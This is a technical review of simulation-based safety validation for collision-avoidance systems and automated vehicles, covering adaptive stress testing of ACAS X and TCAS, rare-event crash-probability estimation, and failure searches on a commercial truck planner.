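The experiments used version 0.8.5 of an ACAS X prototype. Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions and speeds for 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from across the United States, and kept each start fixed during its search. The simulated sensors had no errors. The simulated pilots followed every advisory exactly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later change. Only the pilots' own commands varied randomly during a search, and while an advisory was active, these were limited to turns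 and speed changes.

With 2,000 iterations, the search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of the 100 starts. A second test placed three aircraft on a circle, all heading for its center. With 1,000 iterations, the search found an NMAC from 25 of 100 starts.

The number of simulated encounters this took is not entirely clear. The 2015 account describes a search that settles on one seed, then runs the tree search again for the next second. With 2,000 iterations per decision and 50 decisions, that would take up to 100,000 simulated encounters for each start. The 2018 account describes a single loop, which would take 2,000. Both accounts give the same settings and success rates.

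Lee and colleagues also ran plain Monte Carlo on the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time as the tree search. Monte Carlo found no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at any time limit they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit increased.

The comparison is fair for a fixed start, but plain sampling normally draws a new start each time. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA figures in which a later prototype has an NMAC probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, based on about six million encounters generated with the Lincoln Laboratory model. At that rate, 200,000 plain runs with new starts would produce about 35 NMACs. The tree search found 18 in 100 searches, which would total 200,000 runs even at only 2,000 runs each. The two simulations may differ in sensor errors and other details, but this rough comparison suggests that much of the overall risk comes from a few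 dangerous starts, or from disturbances that the search left out. The tree search has a clear advantage when plain sampling finds no failure from a given start, because it can find one and searches for the most likely one.

### What the collisions looked like

Several of the two-aircraft NMACs depended on the timing of a change in altitude. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told the first to climb, but before its pilot responded. The first aircraft then began its climb from below the other. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilots' further delay left too little time to avoid an NMAC, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

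In other encounters, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast, or a pilot maneuvered sharply against the advisory during the five-second delay before obeying it. Sometimes two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues judged these sudden maneuvers even rarer than their model implied, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. The search finds the most likely failure under the model, so it favors maneuvers whose probability the model overestimates.

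The most useful discovery for the designers involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, sending one up and the other down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In some of the encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same advice, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

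Lee and colleagues report a density, not a probability, for each example, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the three-aircraft deadlock. The density depends on the units of the pilots' commands and the number of steps covered, so it is mainly useful for comparing sequences of the same length under the same model. It also doesn't account for how common the starting position is.

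### Failures of one system but not the other

Regulators deciding whether to replace TCAS needed to know where ACAS X might do worse. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for encounters that end in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, identical except for the collision-avoidance system, and gave both the same seeds, so the pilots flew identically until the advisories differed.

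The reward takes the outcome in the ACAS X simulator and subtracts the outcome in the TCAS simulator:

total reward = (R_E or −d₁) − (R_E or −d₂) + sum of (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances with ACAS X and with TCAS. The reward increases when the aircraft come closer together in the first simulator and stay farther apart in the second, while the log densities still favor ordinary flying in both. The bonus must be large so that ACAS X failures score higher than encounters that only have a large difference in miss distance. With no bonus, an encounter in which the aircraft miss by 300 feet with ACAS X and by 3,000 feet with TCAS scores 2,700 points before adding the log densities, while an actual ACAS X failure in which TCAS keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet apart scores only 1,000.

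The team added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew about that kind of failure and wanted to see others. The search then looked for the most likely failure among the kinds the developers had not set aside, rather than the most likely failure overall.

Each start took three hours on one processor, so the 2,700 starts used 8,100 processor-hours, or about eleven processor-months. Each search returned its ten best sequences, and 28 of the resulting 27,000, from only ten starts, contained an NMAC. A second experiment, in the 2018 article, reversed the roles of the two systems to find encounters where TCAS fails and ACAS X does not. It produced 39 NMACs from 22 starts.

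| Failure sought | Starts searched | Iterations | Starts with a failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 (18%) |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 (25%) |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 (0.4%) |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 (0.8%) |

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, because plain Monte Carlo studies had also found ACAS X safer. The agreement is weak evidence by itself. Up to ten sequences can come from one start, so it is better to count starts. These split 10 to 22, and a split that uneven would occur about one time in twenty even if the two kinds of failure were equally easy to find. More importantly, the counts measure how often a search succeeded, not how often encounters end in an NMAC. The plain Monte Carlo studies did measure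 that, and they found that ACAS X reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

The individual encounters were more informative. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. At that rate, the vertical gap between them shrinks by about 700 feet during a five-second response delay. ACAS X advised both aircraft to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened its original advisories, which now drove the aircraft back toward each other. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory, and the aircraft passed without an NMAC.

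In two other cases, TCAS prevented the NMAC by alerting earlier. ACAS X deliberately alerts late to avoid unnecessary warnings, so it fails to prevent NMACs in some encounters with fast climbs and descents. One of the two cases began with the aircraft heading apart but turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues could not say how the aircraft would have got into that position.

TCAS had trouble with repeated altitude crossings. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issued its advice just as they crossed in altitude, so following it brought them closer. It then reversed the advice, but the pilots' delay led to two more crossings and an NMAC. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept to its first advice. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X may have done better because it better tracks the other aircraft's altitude, which both systems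 receive only in 25-foot steps.

### What a found failure establishes

A replayed NMAC proves that the failure is possible in the simulator, but does not give its probability. The search chooses its seeds based on earlier results and attaches no importance weights, so the true failure rate cannot be estimated from the share of runs that fail. In 2015, Lee and colleagues listed as future work a way to estimate the overall probability of an event from the search tree.

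Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that knowing the most likely failure is useful partly because no other failure can be more likely. That bound applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability, and it holds only if the search has found the true maximum. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method can converge to a local maximum instead. A failure found this way gives only a lower bound on the likelihood of the most likely failure, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

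For the 82 two-aircraft starts where the search found no near mid-air collision (NMAC), Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable or the search had missed one. Formal methods can answer this question, but only for a given model and set of assumptions.

These gaps mattered less in the development of ACAS X because other methods covered part of them. Large Monte Carlo studies supplied the failure rates, formal methods checked simplified models, and Lee and colleagues describe differential stress testing as one of several tools the FAA used. The designers wanted concrete encounters to study. If ACAS X responded earlier to sudden maneuvers, for example, it would prevent some NMACs but issue more alerts in ordinary traffic. To judge whether that is worthwhile, designers need to know what the remaining failures look like and roughly how plausible they are. An arbitrary failure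 would be much less useful, because almost any system fails if the other aircraft behaves wildly enough.

### Later versions

The experiments tested prototypes of ACAS X, versions 0.8.5 and 0.10.3, so the rates at which the search found failures in them are weak evidence about the finished system. In September 2018 RTCA, the US body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues say that their results contributed to the safety case.

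Koren and colleagues present a more general form of the method's reward, with an adjustable penalty for ending without a failure and optional hints along the way. Where convenient, they replace the log density with a measure of how far a disturbance is from its average. In their example of an automated car at a crosswalk, the search sets the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors directly instead of choosing seeds. Similar actions then have similar effects, which suits deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns what to do in each situation. Other researchers have since used this form of the method on a self-driving truck.

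Katz and colleagues list further applications to flight management systems and language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to shipping. Adaptive stress testing is still often criticized for tending to return a single failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes failure-finding searches in general for this, and estimates the probability of failure instead. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) also estimates this probability, and finds individual failures and the most likely one as by-products.

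## Crash probabilities of automated cars in simulation

The designers of ACAS X mainly wanted to see concrete failures. With automated cars, the public mainly wants to know the failure rate, and whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The obvious way to measure this is to let the cars drive and count the crashes.

### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how many miles that would take. Their benchmark is the US death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer follows from the same calculation that gave the limit of 3/N for N clean runs. With F as the death rate per mile, the chance of n miles without a death, (1 − F)^n, must fall to 5% for 95% confidence:

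n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Measuring a death rate at the human level to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of a hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to record that many. Crashes of any severity are easier to study. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show a rate no worse than that.

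Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate the safety of automated cars before they go on sale, and that developers need other methods. Simulation avoids the danger of road testing and the cost of the cars, but plain Monte Carlo must simulate just as many miles.

### A learned model of highway traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They tested two research driving programs as black boxes. One relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the other steered using rendered camera images as well as lidar.

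Five other cars shared the road with the tested car. To model their drivers, O'Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks to imitate human driving in US Department of Transportation recordings of the same road. They then fitted a normal distribution to 404 of the networks' parameters. Each simulated run used a new set of parameters drawn from this distribution, and so a new style of driving. Including the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, the search covered about 500 variables.

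Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision, roughly the time left before impact if the cars continued as they were going. A run counted as dangerous if this time fell below a threshold. To keep the importance weights stable with so many variables, O'Kelly and colleagues let the proposal shift the mean of each driving-style number by at most 0.01. They also limited how far the starting conditions could depart from the base distribution. Under the fitted proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it were 20% faster.

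For the lidar program, they checked the results against 1.3 million plain runs. The table gives each estimate with its standard error:

| Threshold (seconds) | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 runs from the proposal | 100,000 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | (1.24 ± 0.31) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.98 ± 0.89) × 10⁻⁵ | (2.0 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.15 | (8.1 ± 0.8) × 10⁻⁵ | (6.6 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁵ | (10.0 ± 3.2) × 10⁻⁵ |
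| 0.19 | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ | (1.32 ± 0.12) × 10⁻³ |
| 0.20 | (1.86 ± 0.04) × 10⁻³ | (1.64 ± 0.14) × 10⁻³ | (1.85 ± 0.14) × 10⁻³ |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo, based on how many more dangerous runs the proposal produces. The standard errors show a smaller gain. The proposal reduced the variance about fourfold at a threshold of 0.15, but not at all at 0.20. Fitting the proposal also took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times as many runs as the final batch. If they had spent all 600,000 runs on plain sampling, the standard error at a threshold of 0.14 would have been about 0.46 × 10⁻⁵, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

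The method did better on the camera program, where it used only 20,000 runs for fitting and 50,000 for the final batch. At three of the four thresholds, the variance was four to eight times smaller than with 50,000 plain runs, and at the fourth it was slightly larger.

The proposal may also have missed some dangerous runs. For the lidar program, its estimates were lower than those of the large plain sample at three of the four thresholds. For the camera program, they were lower at all four, in one case by a factor of 2.3. Most of these gaps are within sampling error, and they are not independent, because the estimates at every threshold come from the same runs. But a proposal that seldom draws some heavily weighted failures would produce the same pattern.

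A short time to collision is also not quite the same as a crash. Raising the threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds increases the probability 150-fold, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time from the center of the tested car, which gives sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions. The most extreme events therefore included many sideswipes.

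In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used adaptive importance sampling to evaluate OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system. They describe their study as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

### Training the traffic on its dangerous moments

Changing only a small part of the traffic gave a much larger speed-up. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used recorded driving to build a traffic model in which each car chooses one of 33 actions ten times a second: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Eight neighboring cars driving 400 meters at 30 meters per second make more than a thousand choices. Altering all of them would multiply so many weights together that the product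 would vary wildly.

Feng and colleagues alter the probabilities of only a few of the cars' choices. At each dangerous moment, their method picks the car that poses the greatest threat and a dangerous maneuver for it. A neural network then sets the probability that the car carries out the maneuver. All the other cars drive as they normally would, so their choices have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and don't change the weight.

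Training such a network is hard because almost every moment of driving is harmless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the outcome of a run affects what the network learns about every step in it, so the network has trouble identifying the few steps that mattered. Feng and colleagues delete the harmless steps and join the dangerous ones together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to do this, while the same network trained on every step did not.

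For estimation, the network has to reduce the variance as well as cause crashes. If P is the base distribution, q the proposal being trained and b the distribution that supplies the training runs, the reward for a run x is

reward = −(P(x)/q(x)) × (P(x)/b(x)) if the run ends in a crash, and 0 otherwise

Averaging the reward over runs drawn from b cancels b and leaves minus the sum of P(x)²/q(x) over all crashes. That sum is the average squared weight of a run from q, counting runs that don't crash as zero, so a higher average reward means a lower variance. Training therefore minimizes the variance directly, unlike the cross-entropy method.

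Feng and colleagues kept b fixed throughout training. When they drew the training runs from the proposal itself, the proposal produced more and more crashes, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. A proposal trained only on its own samples gets little information about the crashes it rarely draws.

In the main test, a driving model traveled 400 meters on a simulated two-lane highway and crashed with probability 1.58 × 10⁻⁷. The trained traffic raised the share of runs that crashed to 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times higher. Feng and colleagues compared how many runs each approach needed for a confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, which takes plain Monte Carlo about 30 crashes:

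| Test | Plain runs | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 meters | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 × 10⁶ | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts exclude training. But the same trained traffic also sped up the testing of a second driving model about a thousandfold without any adjustment, so developers can train the traffic once and use it to test several systems.

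The check on the 400-meter test is unusually strong for such a rare event. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain simulations, which would produce about 37 crashes at the reported rate. The weighted estimate matched these runs on crash rate, types of crash and speeds at impact. With about 37 crashes, the plain estimate has a relative error of about 16%, so the check would show it if the weighted estimate missed half of the crashes, but might not if it missed a tenth.

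Weight dispersion was the main limit on the speed-up. By the variance formula given earlier, the 91,000 runs correspond to a squared relative error of about 3,000 for a single run. Event scarcity accounts for only about 310 of this, and weight dispersion accounts for the rest, roughly nine tenths. Causing more crashes would therefore help little unless their weights were also more equal.

The last two rows come from tests in which a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on an empty track while a simulator fed it virtual traffic. These speed-ups are less certain than the others because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests to check the answer, and because the measured precision depends on the weights observed in fewer than 200 drives.

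### What practitioners make of it in 2026

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing automated driving to 21 practitioners at one long-established car company and recorded their reactions. One of the papers, by Ji and colleagues (2025), uses subset simulation to estimate the failure probability of black-box driving software. The method fits a distribution of scenarios to recorded traffic in which one car follows another, scores each simulated scenario by its risk, and samples scenarios using Markov chains that adapt their moves.

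The practitioners said they already used similar techniques. Their main complaint was that scenario spaces have too many dimensions. They noted that even simple scenarios need many parameters, and that published studies often do not make clear which ones they vary.

Au and Beck designed subset simulation for ground motions with 1,500 variables, so the number of variables cannot be the whole difficulty. Those variables, however, are independent and normal, with a known distribution. In traffic, a driver's speed, gap and braking depend on one another and on what everyone nearby is doing, and engineers have to estimate these relationships from data. The practitioners also raised this problem when discussing a different paper, saying that statistical models of scenarios must capture complex correlations.

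The driving software can also make the search harder. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test but fail an easier one of the same kind. A method that works through levels relies on near misses leading to crashes. If an autopilot crashes in one scenario but comfortably passes similar ones, the score gives little warning of the crash.

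Li and colleagues object that many methods generate situations no car could handle, then count the resulting crashes as the autopilot's fault. Importance weighting partly addresses this objection, because a very unlikely maneuver adds almost nothing to the estimated crash probability. But the estimate still includes crashes the tested car could not have avoided. O'Kelly and colleagues deliberately do not assign blame, arguing that any rule for doing so would be subjective.

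Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues reviewed, 16 are about generating critical scenarios, and only the one by Ji and colleagues is described as estimating the probability of failure.

### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

These studies compute standard errors from the observed weights, which can look steady even when the runs have missed a whole type of failure. A stricter approach is to compute an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence for a given number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a limit for importance sampling.

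They draw a share α of the samples from a distribution aimed at the suspected failures and the rest from the base distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure probability is then at most

m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here m is the importance-sampling estimate from N runs and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. A good proposal makes V small. The last term allows for heavily weighted failures that did not appear in the N runs.

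Dietrich and colleagues tested the new upper limit for failure probability on a car that brakes to keep its distance from the one ahead and on a simulated four-propeller drone. The drone left its permitted range of heights in about 1.37% of runs. A million runs gave a new limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling, both at 99.9999% confidence. The failure probability in the braking test was 0.845%, so neither failure was rare.

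For rare failures, the last term removes the advantage over plain sampling. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/N, and W is always greater than 1. Certifying a probability below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take at least 8.6 billion runs, while plain sampling needs 3 billion runs without a failure. In the 400-meter highway test, the last term would stay above 30% of the crash probability until N reached at least 180 million, about as many runs as plain Monte Carlo required.

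If the aimed part of the proposal misses a one-in-a-billion failure, the samples from the base distribution will almost never include it either, as in the example with failures on two sides. An estimate of a tiny probability from a few thousand runs therefore always relies on the assumption that the search has covered the important failures, and a better inequality could not remove the need for it.

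### A probability under a traffic model

Even a perfectly sampled estimate gives the probability of a crash only in simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues argue that their estimate can represent safety on real roads because their simulated traffic comes entirely from recorded driving. Their 234 million plain runs used the same traffic model, so they tested the sampling but not this claim. The 1.3 million plain runs by O'Kelly and colleagues also tested only the sampling.

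A made-up example shows how much the traffic model matters. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once every 1,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these cut-ins causes a crash. Cut-ins then cause 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile. All other causes together add 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the true rate is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The traffic model is accurate except that its drivers cut in only once every 10,000 miles. The simulated crash rate is therefore 10⁻⁷ + 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of 8.5.

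Better sampling does not correct the estimate, which only gets closer to the wrong number. Reducing the relative error from 10% to 1% narrows the 95% confidence interval from about (0.96–1.44) × 10⁻⁷ to about (1.18–1.22) × 10⁻⁷, but the true rate is far outside both intervals.

The size of the error depends on what share of real crashes involve the maneuver. If cut-ins caused half of them, the estimate would be 1.8 times too low, and if they caused a tenth, only 1.1 times. Large errors can also build up from small ones. Suppose a model chooses an action ten times a second and, at each step, underestimates the probability that a driver keeps braking hard by 20%. A full second of hard braking is then about nine times too rare, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11.

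O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability is meaningful only if the base distribution is accurate, but say the method can still find dangerous scenarios when it isn't. In the example, where the model makes cut-ins ten times too rare, a search would still find the cut-in crashes, and they would rank as the leading cause. If the model made cut-ins a hundred times too rare, they would account for only 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, and the designers would rank them below the other causes.

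One reply to the objection is that developers can fit the model to recorded traffic. This is easier than measuring crashes directly, because the recordings need to contain only the maneuver, such as a cut-in, and simulation can then estimate how often it leads to a crash. About 100,000 miles of recordings would include a hundred cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10%, while observing a hundred crashes would take about 100 million miles. O'Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned driver models matched recorded drivers on measures such as hard braking and lane changes, but they also point out that recordings of human traffic do not show how people behave around automated cars. Feng and colleagues model other vehicles and the shape of the road, but leave weather and several other conditions for later work.

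Sensitivity checks are another partial answer, and importance sampling allows them without new simulations. To test the effect of more frequent cut-ins, an analyst can recompute the weights of the finished runs with a new base distribution. In the example, raising the cut-in rate threefold gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile, and raising it tenfold gives the correct 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The analyst would learn that the estimate depends mainly on cut-ins and that their frequency deserves more data. However, someone has to think of varying the cut-in rate, and reweighting cannot add a maneuver that the proposal never draws. Practitioners are still looking for ways to judge whole simulators. Participants who ranked open questions for Song and colleagues rated the credibility of simulation 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, the third-highest rating of twelve.

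Real crash data provide the most direct check, and exposing a large error takes far fewer miles than proving safety. Over five million miles, the faulty model predicts 0.6 crashes, but the true rate would produce about five. The chance of seeing three or more crashes is 88% at the true rate and only 2% at the predicted rate. The fleet of a hundred cars would cover that distance in less than three months. Deaths are rarer, so checking a predicted death rate takes far more miles. If a simulator predicted a tenth of the human death rate but the true rate equaled the human one, a comparable test would take about 470 million miles, or 21 years for that fleet.

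## Finding collisions of a commercial self-driving truck

Most of the driving programs in the previous studies were research software, for which collisions can be easy to find. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two failure searches on the planning software of a commercial trucking system. The commercial planner never collided in their plain Monte Carlo runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic that academic studies often use, collided 40.1% of the time.

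Warner and colleagues call their study the first to apply adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling to a commercial trucking system. The claim covers only these two methods, since Norden and colleagues had already used a form of multilevel splitting on OpenPilot. Three of the nine authors work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that helped fund the study. Torc plans to bring autonomous long-haul trucks to market in the United States in 2027, according to its article *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

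### A car that is not quite where it seems

The truck drives along a simulated highway while another vehicle merges into its lane just ahead. At every time step, the test adds an error to the nearest vehicle's position as given to the planner, so the planner reacts to a vehicle slightly ahead of, behind or beside the real one. A collision with the real vehicle counts as a failure. The planner uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among possible paths, then refines its choice by numerical optimization, but the searches treat the planner as a black box.

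FreightWaves' *Torc Robotics takes autonomous trucks into Michigan’s snow and ice* reports that Torc is moving to a system of learned components that engineers can train together as one neural network. Engineers may learn little about that system from collisions of the older kind of planner.

The base distribution of the errors is normal with mean zero, and the standard deviation grows with distance:

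lengthwise standard deviation = 0.02 × (distance ahead) + 1

sideways standard deviation = 0.00625 × (distance to the side) + 0.2

If the units are meters, the perceived position of a car 50 meters ahead and 4 meters to the side has a typical error of 2 meters lengthwise and about 22 centimeters sideways.

These figures are a specification limit, and Warner and colleagues did not measure them on a real sensor. They reason that a sensor within the limit makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. Using a limit avoids an expensive measurement that would apply to only one set of hardware.

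The argument covers the size of the errors but not their duration. The noise model draws a new error at each step, but *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists sudden jumps and bounded bias as common perception errors alongside measurement noise. Under the truck study's model, the chance that a car appears at least half a standard deviation too far left for twenty steps in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A badly aligned sensor could produce such a run on every trip while staying within a limit on error size.

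How long a detection failure lasts can matter a great deal. In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate for the car ahead above about 75% did not prevent more collisions. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect.

### Two searches

Here a neural network sets the position errors directly, whereas adaptive stress testing of ACAS X chose random seeds by tree search. Warner and colleagues trained the network with Soft Actor-Critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps some randomness in its choices. The reward again adds the log density of each disturbance and penalizes runs that end without a collision, with a larger penalty the farther apart the vehicles stayed.

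The other search is from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024). Like subset simulation, it aims to produce failures in their natural proportions, but it trains a diffusion model instead of running Markov chains. Training involves adding random noise to examples in many small steps and teaching a neural network to undo each step. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce new examples that resemble the originals.

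In the truck study, each example is a full sequence of position errors, and the score is the smallest distance between the vehicles. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Draw sequences from the base distribution, simulate them and record their scores.
2. Train the diffusion model on the sequences and their scores, so that it can generate sequences for a requested distance.
3. Request distances between the current level and a collision, and simulate the new sequences.
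4. Set the next level at the distance that the least safe 30% reach, and retrain the model on sequences at or below the level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the level reaches a collision.

Delecki and colleagues allowed 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. The truck simulator limited Warner and colleagues to 1,000 training runs per search. For diffusion sampling, 500 of these came from the base distribution and 500 from the model.

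### Frequent failures and likely failures

After training, they evaluated each search on fresh runs:

| Method | Training runs | Training runs that collided | Evaluation runs | Evaluation runs that collided | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | – | – | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 87.7% | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
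| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 2.4% | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Finding a collision cost $0.012 with stress testing and $0.648 with diffusion sampling, counting only the rental of one cloud computer and not training. The diffusion model produced nine collisions, which is 3.0% of 300, although the published table gives 3.1%.

Stress testing caused collisions about thirty times as often as diffusion sampling, but with far less probable noise. The log-probability is the sum of the log densities of the errors up to the collision, and the two methods' averages differ by about 1,380. Taken at face value, a typical noise sequence from stress testing has a density e¹³⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁹⁹, times lower than one from diffusion sampling. Longer runs add more terms to the sum and could explain part of the gap, but the stress-testing runs would have to last nearly twice as long to explain all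 of it.

Errors only about twice their usual size throughout a 500-step run would be enough to produce a ratio this extreme. Such a sequence is practically impossible under the noise model because the model draws every error independently. A model in which errors persist from one step to the next could rank the failures quite differently.

Stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure, but the diffusion results indicate that it did not do so here. The reward helps explain why. In the main experiment, a run without a collision lost 5,000 points plus the distance penalty. The learner maximizes its average reward over many runs, so raising the chance of a collision by ten percentage points is worth at least 500 points. It can therefore increase its average reward by adding noise to make collisions more certain, even if this makes the sequences e⁵⁰⁰ times less likely.

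The trial runs used to choose the settings show the same trade-off. With a penalty of 500, stress testing found collisions in 45% of runs, at an average log-probability of −2,465. With a penalty of 10,000, it found them in 96% of runs, at −5,360. The trade-off did not always hold, since a fixed penalty of 1,000 produced more collisions than 500 and a slightly higher log-probability. Two other settings produced collisions in only 3% of runs, with log-probabilities of −1,186 and −1,885. So the contrast between the two searches depends partly on how the user sets up stress testing.

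Delecki and colleagues had compared the methods on a problem where they knew the answer. A simulated moon lander with noisy readings of its position and tilt misses its landing pad with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. They collected 1,000 failures from two billion plain runs, then counted how many were close to a failure that each method had generated. Each search could run up to 100,000 simulations.

| Method | Generated runs that failed | True failures with a generated failure nearby |
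|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 66.7% | 87.6% |

The lander result is much stronger evidence than the truck study that diffusion sampling can cover the likely failures, and the lander's failures are also known to be rare. With a hundredth of the lander's budget, the truck's diffusion model reached a collision rate of only 3%.

Warner and colleagues report that the diffusion collisions were about as likely as ordinary noise sequences. Collisions can still be rare, because a sequence with an ordinary density can belong to a rare type. For example, every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses is equally probable, but only about one in 1.8 billion contains 80 or more heads.

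A diffusion model can also miss some kinds of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained one model for a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle approached from any of four roads. Failures were much more frequent when the other vehicle came from the north. These failures soon dominated the training data and the model missed those involving the other roads, so Wang and colleagues had to train a separate model for each road.

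### Sorting the collisions

An engineer cannot tell from a list of several hundred position errors what went wrong. Warner and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis to the lists from 300 collisions found in stress testing. This method finds the directions in which the lists vary most, so a few coordinates can summarize each one. They then grouped the collisions by these coordinates and converted the center of each group back into a noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure".

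They found three groups. The reconstructed sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. The trained network also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the merging car's target distance was 5 meters longer or shorter. The failures therefore do not depend on one exact arrangement of the vehicles.

To cause a collision, the noise has to shift the car's apparent position to the left, but the stress-testing sequences first shifted it to the right. This unnecessary shift makes the sequences less probable, which is further evidence that the search had not reached the most likely failure. Although the stress-testing failures fell into three groups, Warner and colleagues think the method tends to repeat a single pattern. They describe the diffusion failures as more diverse, but they did not group those failures in the same way, and nine collisions are too few to judge diversity.

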